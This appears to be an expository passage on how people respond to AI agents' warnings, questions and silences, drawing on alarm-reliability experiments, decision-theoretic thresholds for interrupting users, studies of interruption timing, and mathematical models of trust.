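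If there were a crossover, needless interruptions would make the bookkeeper take real warnings less seriously and also spend time checking work that the agent was right not to flag.

### Crying wolf

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, after many false ones. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes how cancelling a threat weakens people's fear of the next similar one. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, participants usually responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

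Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true. In this pattern, called *probability matching*, someone who expects a quarter of the alarms to be true responds to about a quarter of them. The other participants responded to all alarms or to none.

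Matching was less common in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. They had 56 students do mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers of a chemical as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and the students couldn't check them. By the second half, students acted on about 16% of alarms in the 10% group and almost all in the 70% and 90% groups.

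Where at most half of the alarms were true, the averages looked like matching, but individuals used different strategies. Of the 35 people in those groups, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some, and 3 acted on nearly all. Strategies can also change with practice. In one experiment, many of the 41 participants adopted an all-or-none strategy as they gained experience. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists that experiment alongside *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*.

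The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when participants could check the alarms. In the second experiment, 80 students could look up a container's true condition, which took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic. Even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked nearly every alarm. This left less time for arithmetic. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

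Making the check take 14 seconds changed little, but adding a third task had more effect. Participants in the 10% group now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. Participants in the 30% group still checked most of theirs. Manzey and colleagues conclude that easy checks and a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect.

People also checked more often when silence was slightly less reliable. In the second experiment, they checked almost none of the all-clear signals when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the third task to do, they checked only about 9%. Busy users may therefore rely on an agent's silence because they have no time to check.

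### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Under the earlier rule for checking, the bookkeeper should heed warnings when their positive predictive value, the share that are warranted, is above *c*/*L*, the time a check takes divided by the loss it prevents. A check takes 2 minutes and a loss is 15 minutes, so she breaks even at 13%. When 15% of warnings are warranted, checking all 585 takes 1,170 minutes and prevents 90 losses totalling 1,350 minutes, so heeding them is slightly better. At the loosest threshold in the table, only 5% are warranted, and she would save time by ignoring them all.

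If each dangerous action would instead destroy ten hours of work, *L* is 600 minutes and the threshold drops to 0.3%. She should then check every warning, even if 98% are false. Unflagged actions are also riskier when danger is common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, an unflagged action has a 1 in 87 chance of destroying ten hours of work, an average loss of about 7 minutes, so she should check the unflagged actions too.

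Ignoring warnings about duplicate donor records can be sensible, but the same habit can be a serious lapse if a user carries it over to deletions or other actions that could do serious harm. It is also a lapse to keep ignoring warnings after they have become more reliable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that danger strongly affected how people rated the AI's mistakes, so users do seem to consider the stakes when asked for their opinions. But someone who dismisses hundreds of similar prompts a week may stop noticing which ones are dangerous.

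Probability matching is harder to defend. If the bookkeeper checks a random 15% of her 585 warnings, she spends about 176 minutes and catches 13 or 14 of the 90 dangerous actions. She loses about 1,150 minutes to the rest, for a total of over 1,320, compared with 1,170 for checking every warning. Matching is a random mix of checking every warning and ignoring every warning, so the average time lost always lies between the averages for those two strategies. It could still be useful, because a user who checks a few warnings can find out whether their reliability has changed, which she cannot do if she ignores them all.

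People's behaviour also suggests that they care about more than the payoffs a researcher sets. Manzey and colleagues penalised needless interventions and missed faults equally in a simulated chemical plant. When 90% of alarms were true, participants often acted without checking and accepted a 10% risk of intervening needlessly. But when only 10% were true, they checked almost every alarm rather than accept a 10% risk of missing a fault. They may have reasonably believed that missing a fault in a chemical plant is worse. In Schuler's experiments, participants accepted lower accuracy in detecting threats so that they could pay more attention to their other task, which a researcher who counts only ignored alarms would see as a failure.

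### Where agents differ from alarms

When the charity's agent asks whether two Maria Jensens are the same donor, it reports a gap in its own information, whereas a smoke detector reports on a room. The question may therefore be justified even if the agent would have guessed correctly. Suppose it asks only when its guesses would be right 70% of the time. Seven questions in ten will then look needless, but the other three will prevent errors. That 30% error rate is well above the 13% at which answering becomes worthwhile on the bookkeeper's figures, if an answer takes her as long as a check. If she counts every confirmed guess as a false alarm, she will undervalue the questions.

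When an agent warns about its own work, the mistaken assumption that causes an error may also prevent the warning. If it treats last year's exchange rates as current, it will convert donations wrongly and have no reason to flag the results. Its misses may therefore cluster in particular kinds of work, so an agent that averages 1 dangerous unflagged action in 940 could still get one kind of task wrong every time. Over-reliance may do the most harm where one mistaken assumption causes both the error and the silence. A separate program that screens the agent's actions would help if it didn't share that assumption.

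Users of agents also get less feedback than participants in these experiments. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial. If the bookkeeper rejects a deletion, she may never learn whether it would have done harm, and she may not discover a missed error until a donor complains months later. Needless interruptions are obvious at once, so they may dominate her impression of the agent. False alarms could therefore affect reliance on silence more with agents than with simple alarms.

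Agents can also explain why they stopped. If the agent reports that 12 of the 214 rows it is about to delete have no matching duplicate, the bookkeeper can check those 12. The experiments with checkable alarms suggest that being able to check would make her less likely to ignore the warning. But participants in those experiments could check the alarms against data that was always correct. An agent's reason may be wrong, so it helps most when it points to something the user can verify herself.

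The reasons an agent gives for a warning need not be long. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared fully specified alerts in a time-critical task with underspecified ones, which left people to work out part of the meaning. By the end of a trial, people had resolved the underspecified alerts only 2.6 percentage points less often. An agent could also grade its warnings by how likely danger is. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms have improved decisions when people had no other information to check.

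An agent's threshold may also change while someone is using it. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to interrupt less, it might move from the first row of the table to the fourth. She would see 172 interruptions instead of 585, and a larger share of them would be warranted. But the chance of danger in an unflagged action would rise from 1 in 940 to 1 in 360, and she would see no sign of the increase. A software update could have the same effect without her asking. Participants in the alarm experiments worked with a fixed threshold, and Manzey and colleagues gave theirs a table of the system's hits, misses and false alarms.

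The base-rate arithmetic applies to any agent, provided someone can say which actions count as dangerous. People will probably also heed an agent's warnings less when a smaller share are warranted, and check them more when checking is easy and they have time, since neither finding should depend on how the warning arises. It is less certain that users will judge an agent's interruptions and its silence separately, because the same agent also does the work, talks to them and sometimes refuses. The laboratory figures for how often people ignore warnings may not transfer either. In Manzey and colleagues' study, about 5% of containers were faulty even in the group with the fewest faults, and dangerous actions by a good agent may be far rarer.

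A new experiment could vary an agent's false alarms and misses independently and measure how often users check the work it did without interrupting. Halfway through, the researchers could raise the agent's threshold for interrupting and tell only some of the users. If the others kept relying on silence as before, their reliance would be based on a record that no longer described the agent. The experiment should run long enough for habits to form. A 2026 experiment on permission prompts, discussed with coding agents below, begins to do this. The new experiment would not settle where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much each interruption burdens the user and how useful her answer is.

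## When an agent should ask: the price and value of a question

An agent's threshold for interrupting should depend on how much time and trouble a question causes the user and how much her answer saves. Suppose a charity's agent finds two donor records under the name Maria Jensen and asks the bookkeeper whether they belong to the same person. Answering takes her a minute or two. If the agent instead merges the records and they belong to different women, she may spend half an hour separating them and apologizing to both donors.

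### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied decision theory to the choice of whether to ask the user. Mixed initiative means that either the user or the software can start the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

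Each option has one value if she wants an appointment and another if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she wants one, the expected value of an option is *p* times the first value plus (1 − *p*) times the second. The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a donor's email says he may drop by on Tuesday, and the options have these invented values on a scale from 0 to 1.

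| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

On average, acting is worth *p*, asking 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing 1 − 0.7*p*. The agent should do nothing when *p* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 89%, and act when it is above 89%. Asking is best when the agent is unsure because it is worth at least 0.8 in both columns, although another option is better in each.

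These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the bookkeeper is concentrating on the accounts and a question is worth 0.1 less to her in both columns, the range for asking shrinks to between 38% and 78%. If it is worth 0.3 less, the agent should never ask, and should act only when *p* is above 59%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, while failing to act does more harm when she is in a hurry. The agent therefore can't decide whether to act just from knowing that she is busy.

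When LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of asking, and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial service because a small, correct step saves the user from having to undo a larger, wrong one. The charity's agent could finish the letters to all the other donors and leave the two for Maria Jensen as drafts.

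Horvitz's paper mainly describes a method. It includes data from several users on when they were ready for help, but no experiment testing whether the thresholds improved their work or their trust.

### A threshold for questions

Once a user has given an order, doing nothing is usually not an option. The agent can ask what she meant or go ahead with its best guess. Let *q* be the chance that it has misread her, *L* the cost of a misreading, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Assume for now that her answer always settles the matter. Going ahead then costs *qL* on average and asking costs *c*, so the agent should ask when *qL* > *c*, or:

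*q* > *c*/*L*

With *L* = 30 minutes and *c* = 1.5 minutes, the threshold is 5%. At *q* = 20%, a question saves the bookkeeper an average of 4.5 minutes (6 minutes of expected loss minus 1.5 for the interruption). At *q* = 2%, it wastes an average of 0.9 minutes.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier rule for when a user should check a result, but here the agent decides, so it needs a good estimate of *q*. Moore's finding that language models are most overconfident on hard tasks suggests that they will ask too rarely where questions matter most. If an agent estimates *q* at 3% when it is really 10%, it won't ask, and the bookkeeper will lose an average of 3 minutes instead of 1.5.

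If an agent followed the rule and its estimates were accurate, the bookkeeper would also know that whenever it didn't ask, the chance it had misread the request was at most 5%. She could use that to decide what to check. She would still have to watch for other errors, since an agent can understand a request but carry it out badly.

### Why careless answers make asking worth less

Suppose the bookkeeper answers only half of the questions carefully and otherwise confirms the agent's guess without reading. A question then prevents a misreading only half as often, so asking is worthwhile when 0.5*qL* > *c*, and the threshold for *q* rises to 10%. More generally, if she answers a share *a* of the questions carefully, the threshold is *c*/(*aL*).

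The threshold for asking rises further if she answers carelessly half of the time by picking one of two readings at random. A quarter of her answers will then be wrong, and some of these will overrule a correct guess by the agent. Wrong answers add an average of 7.5 minutes per question to the 1.5 minutes for the interruption, so the agent should ask only when *q* is above 30%.

Asking too often can therefore spoil the questions worth asking. Suppose a job has 100 points where the agent might misunderstand the bookkeeper, with a 20% chance at 20 of them and a 2% chance at the other 80. These are the results in minutes, compared with an agent that never asks.

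| Questions | Cost of asking | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 doubtful points, answered carefully | 30 | 120 | 90 saved |
| All 100 points, answered carefully | 150 | 168 | 18 saved |
| All 100 points, half answered carefully | 150 | 84 | 66 lost |

The last row assumes that she confirms the agent's guess when she doesn't read the question. It is reasonable for her to answer carelessly when 80 of the questions were hardly worth reading, much as people heed alarms less when many of them are false. But she can't tell which 20 questions are important, so she answers those carelessly too.

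### What an interruption costs

Answering a question may take only seconds, but the interruption can also harm the work that follows. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) reviews experiments in which people worked more slowly when they returned to a task, made more mistakes, or both. In another experiment, interruptions that people could neither predict nor control caused stress that could impair their later performance. In the paper's most serious example, an air traffic controller in Detroit interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

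McFarlane cites a study in which interruptions improved performance in some kinds of work but reduced it on complex tasks. He also cites an experiment in which on-screen messages disrupted data entry more than phone calls or visitors did. This is a problem for designers of agents, because agents' questions tend to appear on the screen where the user is working.

The bookkeeper's 1.5 minutes could consist of 0.5 minutes to read and answer the question, 0.7 to find her place in the accounts again, and 0.3 for a 1% risk of making a mistake there that loses her 30 minutes. She loses the last two amounts even if she answers carelessly. If a careless answer takes her 10 seconds instead of 30, and half of her answers are careless, the threshold is about 9%, hardly lower than the 10% above. Annoyance is harder to convert into minutes, but it matters if it leads her to answer carelessly or turn the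 questions off.

### Four ways to time a question

McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions with 36 participants. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 people jumped, and 80 small matching tasks interrupted the game, which kept running in the background. The interruptions came in one of four ways:

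- *Immediate*: the matching task replaced the game on the screen at once.
- *Negotiated*: a brief flash announced the matching task, and the participant chose when to do it.
- *Mediated*: the software generally held matching tasks back until few people were in the air.
- *Scheduled*: the software held matching tasks back and presented them every 25 seconds.

Participants in McFarlane's experiment saved fewer people when they were interrupted in any way. Negotiated interruptions produced the best performance overall, but participants finished the matching tasks slightly sooner with immediate ones. One participant, whose scores McFarlane gives as an example, saved 80 people in two trials without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate ones, 46 with mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane recommends negotiation except where small delays in handling the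 interruption are critical.

The game differs from office work in ways that probably favour negotiation. It could not be paused, so the timing of an interruption mattered more than it would to someone writing letters. The matching tasks had nothing to do with the game, whereas an agent's question may hold up the user's own job. If the bookkeeper can put off the question about the Marias, she may come back an hour later and find that the agent has done nothing since. The poorer results for mediation may not apply to better mediators, because the one tested judged how busy people were only by counting the figures on the screen.

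LookOut mediated differently, by waiting longer to offer help when an email was longer. Horvitz had found that people took longer to be ready for help with longer emails, up to a point. LookOut also withdrew a question if the user ignored it for a while. Withdrawing it suits an offer of help, but a question that the agent needs answered has to stay visible.

Horvitz also let users set LookOut's thresholds. McFarlane's results give some reason for caution here. He asked participants about their experience and their skill at handling interruptions, and found no strong correlation between their answers and their performance. He thinks the most likely explanation is that people can't judge their own skill at this. If so, they may also misjudge how often an agent should interrupt them.

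More questions can be worth asking if the agent saves them up and asks them together. Ten separate questions take 15 minutes of the bookkeeper's time. If the agent asks them all at once, she needs only 6 minutes, 5 to answer and 1 to return to her work, because she is interrupted only once. Each question then takes 0.6 minutes, and the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. The saving disappears if the agent has to keep working from its guesses in the meantime, because a mistake about one donor may affect everything it does next.

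### What people do when an agent lets them approve everything

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested letting users intervene at every step of an agent's work. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. The agent, which ran on the old model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

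These are the shares of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences across all six tasks were not significant, but involvement had clear effects on individual tasks. The plan for the currency exchanges put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless someone edited the plan. For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who reviewed its actions sometimes caught this. The plan for the alarm was already correct, and letting people edit it made the results worse. Their changes, like the bookkeeper's arbitrary answers, sometimes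 replaced a correct guess with a wrong one.

Choosing better when to involve people would not have helped much unless they also got better at spotting what was wrong. Even picking the best of the four arrangements for each task after the fact would raise the average to only about 60%. Most people who had the chance to correct the currency plan or the itinerary did not do so.

Involvement did not improve the calibration of users' trust either. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Three of the six original plans were flawed. On average across the tasks, participants with no involvement trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Those who reviewed actions but could not edit plans trusted 87% of the sound plans and 89% of the flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking plans mislead people.

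Their measure is somewhat harsh, because it treats trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The plan for the credit card task was imperfect, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because the agent always failed it without user involvement, yet 89% of the group without involvement trusted the plan. After the agent had finished, participants' trust in the results matched the results' correctness about 65% of the time in every group.

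Being involved also had no significant effect on how people rated the agent's competence, its predictability, its developers' intentions or their overall trust in it, but editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating. Of the 124 participants who could change actions, 114 did so at least once.

People might be more careful with their own affairs than these participants, who were exchanging imaginary money and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had found riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk on trust from the effect of bad plans.

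The mistake in the Japan trip suggests asking a narrower kind of question. Choosing an itinerary depends on the user's preferences, which she knows better than the agent does, but judging the structure of a plan requires knowing how the agent works. Morae, a system from 2025, pauses an agent that operates a graphical interface when it reaches a choice that depends on the user's preferences. The user is well placed to make that choice, though she still has to notice which option meets her needs.

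### Offering help and deciding when to ask

A programming assistant that offers unrequested help faces Horvitz's original problem, because it can also do nothing. *Need Help?* (Chen, Mozannar and Zhu, 2024) presents a chat assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and helps programmers fit them into their code. The researchers varied its design in a study of productivity and user experience. Adding the assistant brought significant benefits, but how people used it and how well it worked depended on design details. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu and colleagues, 2025) examines the same trade-off between useful support and interruption.

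Programming suits this kind of help because the assistant can read the code the programmer is working on. This makes its suggestions more relevant and, in Horvitz's terms, gives it better evidence of what the programmer wants. But higher productivity doesn't show that programmers have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and decide whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They criticize many existing safeguards for sorting actions only into safe and unsafe, so that writing to a scratch file may trigger the same response as deleting a home directory. Safety Sentry is meant to ask when an action is acceptable but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and to refuse when the action is unacceptable regardless of what the user wants.

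The model assigns probabilities to executing, asking and refusing. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking. It executes if the result reaches a threshold, τ, and asks if it doesn't. Suppose the probabilities are 55% for executing, 35% for asking and 10% for refusing. The result is 55/90, or 61%, so the model executes if τ is 50% and asks if τ is 70%. A designer can change τ without retraining the model, and the change can't make the model execute a request it would otherwise refuse.

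If that 61% were the true chance that the agent had understood the bookkeeper, her costs would put τ at 95%. But the model was trained on labels for which response is appropriate, so its probabilities may not match the chance of a misreading. A designer would have to check them against actual outcomes before using the bookkeeper's 5% threshold.

Models can err by asking when they should execute (over-asking) or by executing when they should ask (under-asking). On 1,436 labelled actions, DeepSeek-V3 over-asked in only 3.7% of cases but under-asked in more than 57%. The strongest general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the labelled response about 70% to 73% of the time. Safety Sentry was more accurate and kept both kinds of error low, partly because it had been trained on the same kind of labels, while the other models had only a prompt.

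Two language models supplied the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. Some actions came with a short profile of a cautious or permissive user, so the right response to the same action could depend on the user. But these tests used records rather than people, so they measure agreement with the researchers' view of when a question is appropriate, not whether a user would answer it carefully or find it worth her time.

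### Users who look in now and then

Many people do other work while their agent runs. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for such users with 30 participants, who solved arithmetic problems while an agent entered scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two errors in each column of 16 scores. A correct entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, which gave participants a reason to notice the errors.

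Participants did both tasks either alone or with one of three versions of the agent. One had an ordinary chat window, and another added a small window with text summaries of what the agent was doing. The third, Sidekick, added screenshots, colours that signalled trouble, and a narrated replay of what the agent had done while the participant was away.

| | Alone | Chat | Chat with text summaries | Sidekick |
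|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet errors | Not compared | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Workload rating | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

Sidekick's users left significantly fewer errors than users of either other version and did no worse at arithmetic. Their total score was higher than the chat group's, but the difference was not quite significant. They did not switch to the agent more often or spend significantly longer watching it. They rated Sidekick as more helpful, but trusted the system to complete the tasks no more and no less than the other users did. Measuring only trust would have missed that people had become better at intervening when the agent went wrong.

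The text summaries did less well, with a total score not significantly better than working alone. One participant said the display "made it seem everything was fine". A display that looks the same whether or not the agent is in trouble can encourage people to rely on the agent's silence without good reason.

It isn't clear which part of Sidekick helped. Of the 30 participants, 21 mentioned the colours as a clear signal. But the display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two isolated wrong scores in a column would not have triggered it. The screenshots and replays may have been more useful for finding those errors. Sidekick stopped the agent only after more than eight consecutive failures. A separate model checked whether each action had failed by comparing screenshots taken before and after it, so it could detect some mistakes that the agent overlooked.

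*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the whole interface around brief visits. Its prototype, Orvlet, shows each background task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which the user can open to check or adjust the task. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge without taking over the keyboard, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. This is close to McFarlane's negotiated interruption, which did well in his experiment, but the paper reports no test of Orvlet with users.

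Jin and colleagues also note that several tasks may each produce a reasonable request at the same time. Suppose the bookkeeper runs five agents and each asks her six questions an hour. At 1.5 minutes each, the 30 questions take 45 minutes of every hour. Each question is above the 5% threshold and so worth asking by itself, but she will probably start confirming guesses without reading them, which raises the threshold for all five agents. No agent can set its threshold correctly without knowing how many questions the others ask. Grouping the questions would reduce the interruptions, but an urgent one might then wait behind the rest.

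## How trust rises and falls over a series of interactions

Someone who works with an agent every week judges each refusal or interruption against what the agent has done before. A refusal that puts off a new user may hardly matter to someone who has relied on the agent for a year. Researchers have built mathematical models of how trust changes with experience, mostly from studies of people supervising simulated industrial plants or drones. These models track successes and failures, so applying them to refusals and interruptions requires deciding which ones count as successes and which as failures.

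### Lee and Moray's model

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Participants could run each of two pumps and a heater by hand or leave it on automatic (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days (*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). Trust rose slightly while a pump worked reliably and fell sharply after trials 26 and 40.

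Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as depending on the previous level of trust, the plant's output and whether a pump had failed. In simplified form:

*T*ₜ = *aT*ₜ₋₁ + *bP*ₜ − *cF*ₜ

Here *T* is trust, *P* is performance, and *F* is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if not. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous trust that carries over. This carry-over is called *inertia*.

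If *a* is 0.7, *b* is 2.4, *c* is 2 and *P* stays at 1, trust settles at 8 without faults, because 0.7 × 8 + 2.4 = 8. One fault lowers it to 6. It then climbs to 6.6, 7.0 and 7.3 over the next three trials, closing 30% of the remaining gap each time. If the fault persists, trust instead falls to 6, 4.6 and 3.6 over three trials. Inertia slows both recovery and decline. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports this pattern from an experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant, where the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

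The same work found that operators' choice between automatic and manual control corresponded to their trust combined with their confidence in their own skill.

### Guo and Yang's model

In Lee and Moray's model, a fault lowers trust by the same amount after ten trials as after a thousand. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted a model in which trust becomes steadier with experience. They represent a user's history with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Each success adds an amount *w*ˢ to α, and each failure adds *w*ᶠ to β. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible levels of trust from 0 to 1, and the model's prediction is the curve's average:

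trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose the charity bookkeeper from the earlier examples has 8 units of good experience with her agent and 2 of bad, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. A success adds 1 unit of good experience and a failure adds 3 of bad. The agent then stops to ask whether two donors called Maria Jensen are the same person.

- If she regards the question as a failure, her trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. It takes 12 successes to bring it back to 0.80 (20/25).
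- If she regards it as a success, her trust rises to 9/11, or 0.82.
- If she regards it as neither, her trust stays at 0.80.

A colleague with ten times as much experience, 80 units good and 20 bad, also starts at 0.80, but a failure lowers his trust only to 0.78. He still needs 12 successes to recover fully, because the number needed doesn't depend on the length of the history. It is the ratio of good to bad experience multiplied by the ratio of the two weights, which here is 4 × 3. At a trust of 0.95, it would be 19 × 3, or 57.

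If an agent succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at:

*rw*ˢ / (*rw*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ)

With the bookkeeper's weights, her trust in an agent that is right 95% of the time settles at 0.86. If she treats that as the chance that a result is right, it falls just short of the 87% at which she should stop checking donor records, so she will keep checking an agent she should rely on. The 87% threshold already accounts for the fact that an error loses her more time than a check, so if she also gives failures extra weight for that reason, she counts the lost time twice.

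Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials in a session of about an hour. To fit the model to each person, the researchers used the other participants' data along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type.

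The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call the people it fit well "Bayesian decision makers". Others were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. No pattern of stops is likely to calibrate the trust of someone who ignores the agent's performance.

### Whether a stop counts as a failure

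Guo and Yang's Beta model scores each task as a success or a failure, so it can describe how a stop affects trust only after someone has decided which the stop was. The model also assumes that the user learns the result at once. Neither assumption fits when an agent asks a question, because the bookkeeper may not find out whether the question was useful until months later, when one of the Marias writes to her.

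How users classify stops can affect their trust more than whether the stops are good. The earlier agent got 80 of 100 questions right when it answered them all, and 75 right and 10 wrong when it abstained on 15. This is where the bookkeeper's trust would settle in each case if she gave failures three times the weight of successes.

| Agent | How she regards abstentions | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|
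| Answers everything | No abstentions | 0.57 |
| Abstains on 15 of 100 | As failures | 0.50 |
| Abstains on 15 of 100 | As neutral | 0.71 |
| Abstains on 15 of 100 | As successes | 0.75 |

When an agent abstains from questions it would probably have answered wrongly, the answers it does give become more accurate. This raises a user's trust if she ignores the abstentions, but lowers it if she holds them against the agent.

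Users sometimes judge a machine by more than its results. In an experiment with another simulated process plant, any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. A question from an agent may likewise lower trust if it looks like incompetence, even when the finished work is perfect.

A researcher could estimate how users classify stops by adding stops to the model as a third kind of event and finding the weights that best explain users' ratings after each one. The weights might differ between questions and refusals, or between users who know the reason for a stop and users who do not. They would show whether the classification changes with experience, but not why users classify stops as they do.

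### Confidently wrong and needlessly doubtful

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to compare two ways an AI system can misjudge its own answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated system's answer and stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that decision, then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

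In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time and was generally more confident when it was right. For two other groups, the researchers replaced questions 11 to 15. One group saw five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and the other saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. The remaining 45 questions were like the control group's.

After the confidently wrong answers, people bet about 5 cents on average and made the correct decision 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. Right answers given with low confidence reduced bets less, but later earnings were similar. People earned 4.0 cents per question after the confidently wrong answers and 4.2 cents after the right answers given with low confidence, while the control group earned 5.2 cents.

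In the betting game, confident errors harmed trust more than needless doubt did. For an agent that can stop, a confident error is like staying silent when it should have asked, and needless doubt is like asking an unnecessary question. In the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, needless alarms did more harm than missed ones. One possible reason is that the alarms drew people away from another task, whereas a low confidence score in the betting game interrupted nothing.

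Bet size is an imperfect measure of trust in the system. People could bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong, so a low bet showed doubt about their own reading of the system, including its confidence scores. Measuring that doubt is still useful for studying stops, which help only if users can tell what they mean. Betting cautiously reduced participants' earnings. A correct bet won as much as an incorrect bet of the same size lost, so anyone who was right well over half the time would have earned the most on average by always betting 10 cents.

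Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Participants who saw five in a row were still betting only 5.3 cents after question 40, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group. Most of the system's confidence scores had been sound by then, so participants were giving the misleading ones a lot of weight. They may have had reason to, because five misleading scores in a row suggest that the system can be unreliable for several questions at a time.

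Another version of the game mixed trivia with mathematics, and the confident errors came in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so people only partly distinguished between the two. Similarly, a currency conversion error could make the bookkeeper more suspicious of the agent's merged donor lists, even if the agent merges lists well.

### The timing and severity of errors

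In Guo and Yang's model, trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. In Lee and Moray's model, a recent fault matters more than an old one. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to this difference.

In one study, 364 people each saw 14 images with labels that an AI system had supposedly given them. Participants imagined that they were either military operators or moderators protecting children on social media. The system either made no mistakes or made one, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or minor. After the last image, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

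| | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error condition | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor-error condition | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors had almost no effect on trust, no matter when they occurred. A severe error lowered trust, apparently most when it came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

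The effect of timing is less certain than that of severity. The averages of the two groups in the last column differ by 0.14 even though neither group saw any errors, which gives some idea of the noise. The gap between severe errors at the start and at the end is only 0.26, and Freel and colleagues do not list it among their significant comparisons. The interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant when the groups that saw no errors were excluded (p = 0.08). The significant differences between particular conditions were all in the military scenario, where a mistake could have seemed more dangerous.

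Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of late errors to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. But people who saw the error first then watched the system label 13 images correctly, which gave their trust time to recover. A single rating at the end can't show whether a late error reduced trust more than an early one, or reduced it equally but left no time for recovery.

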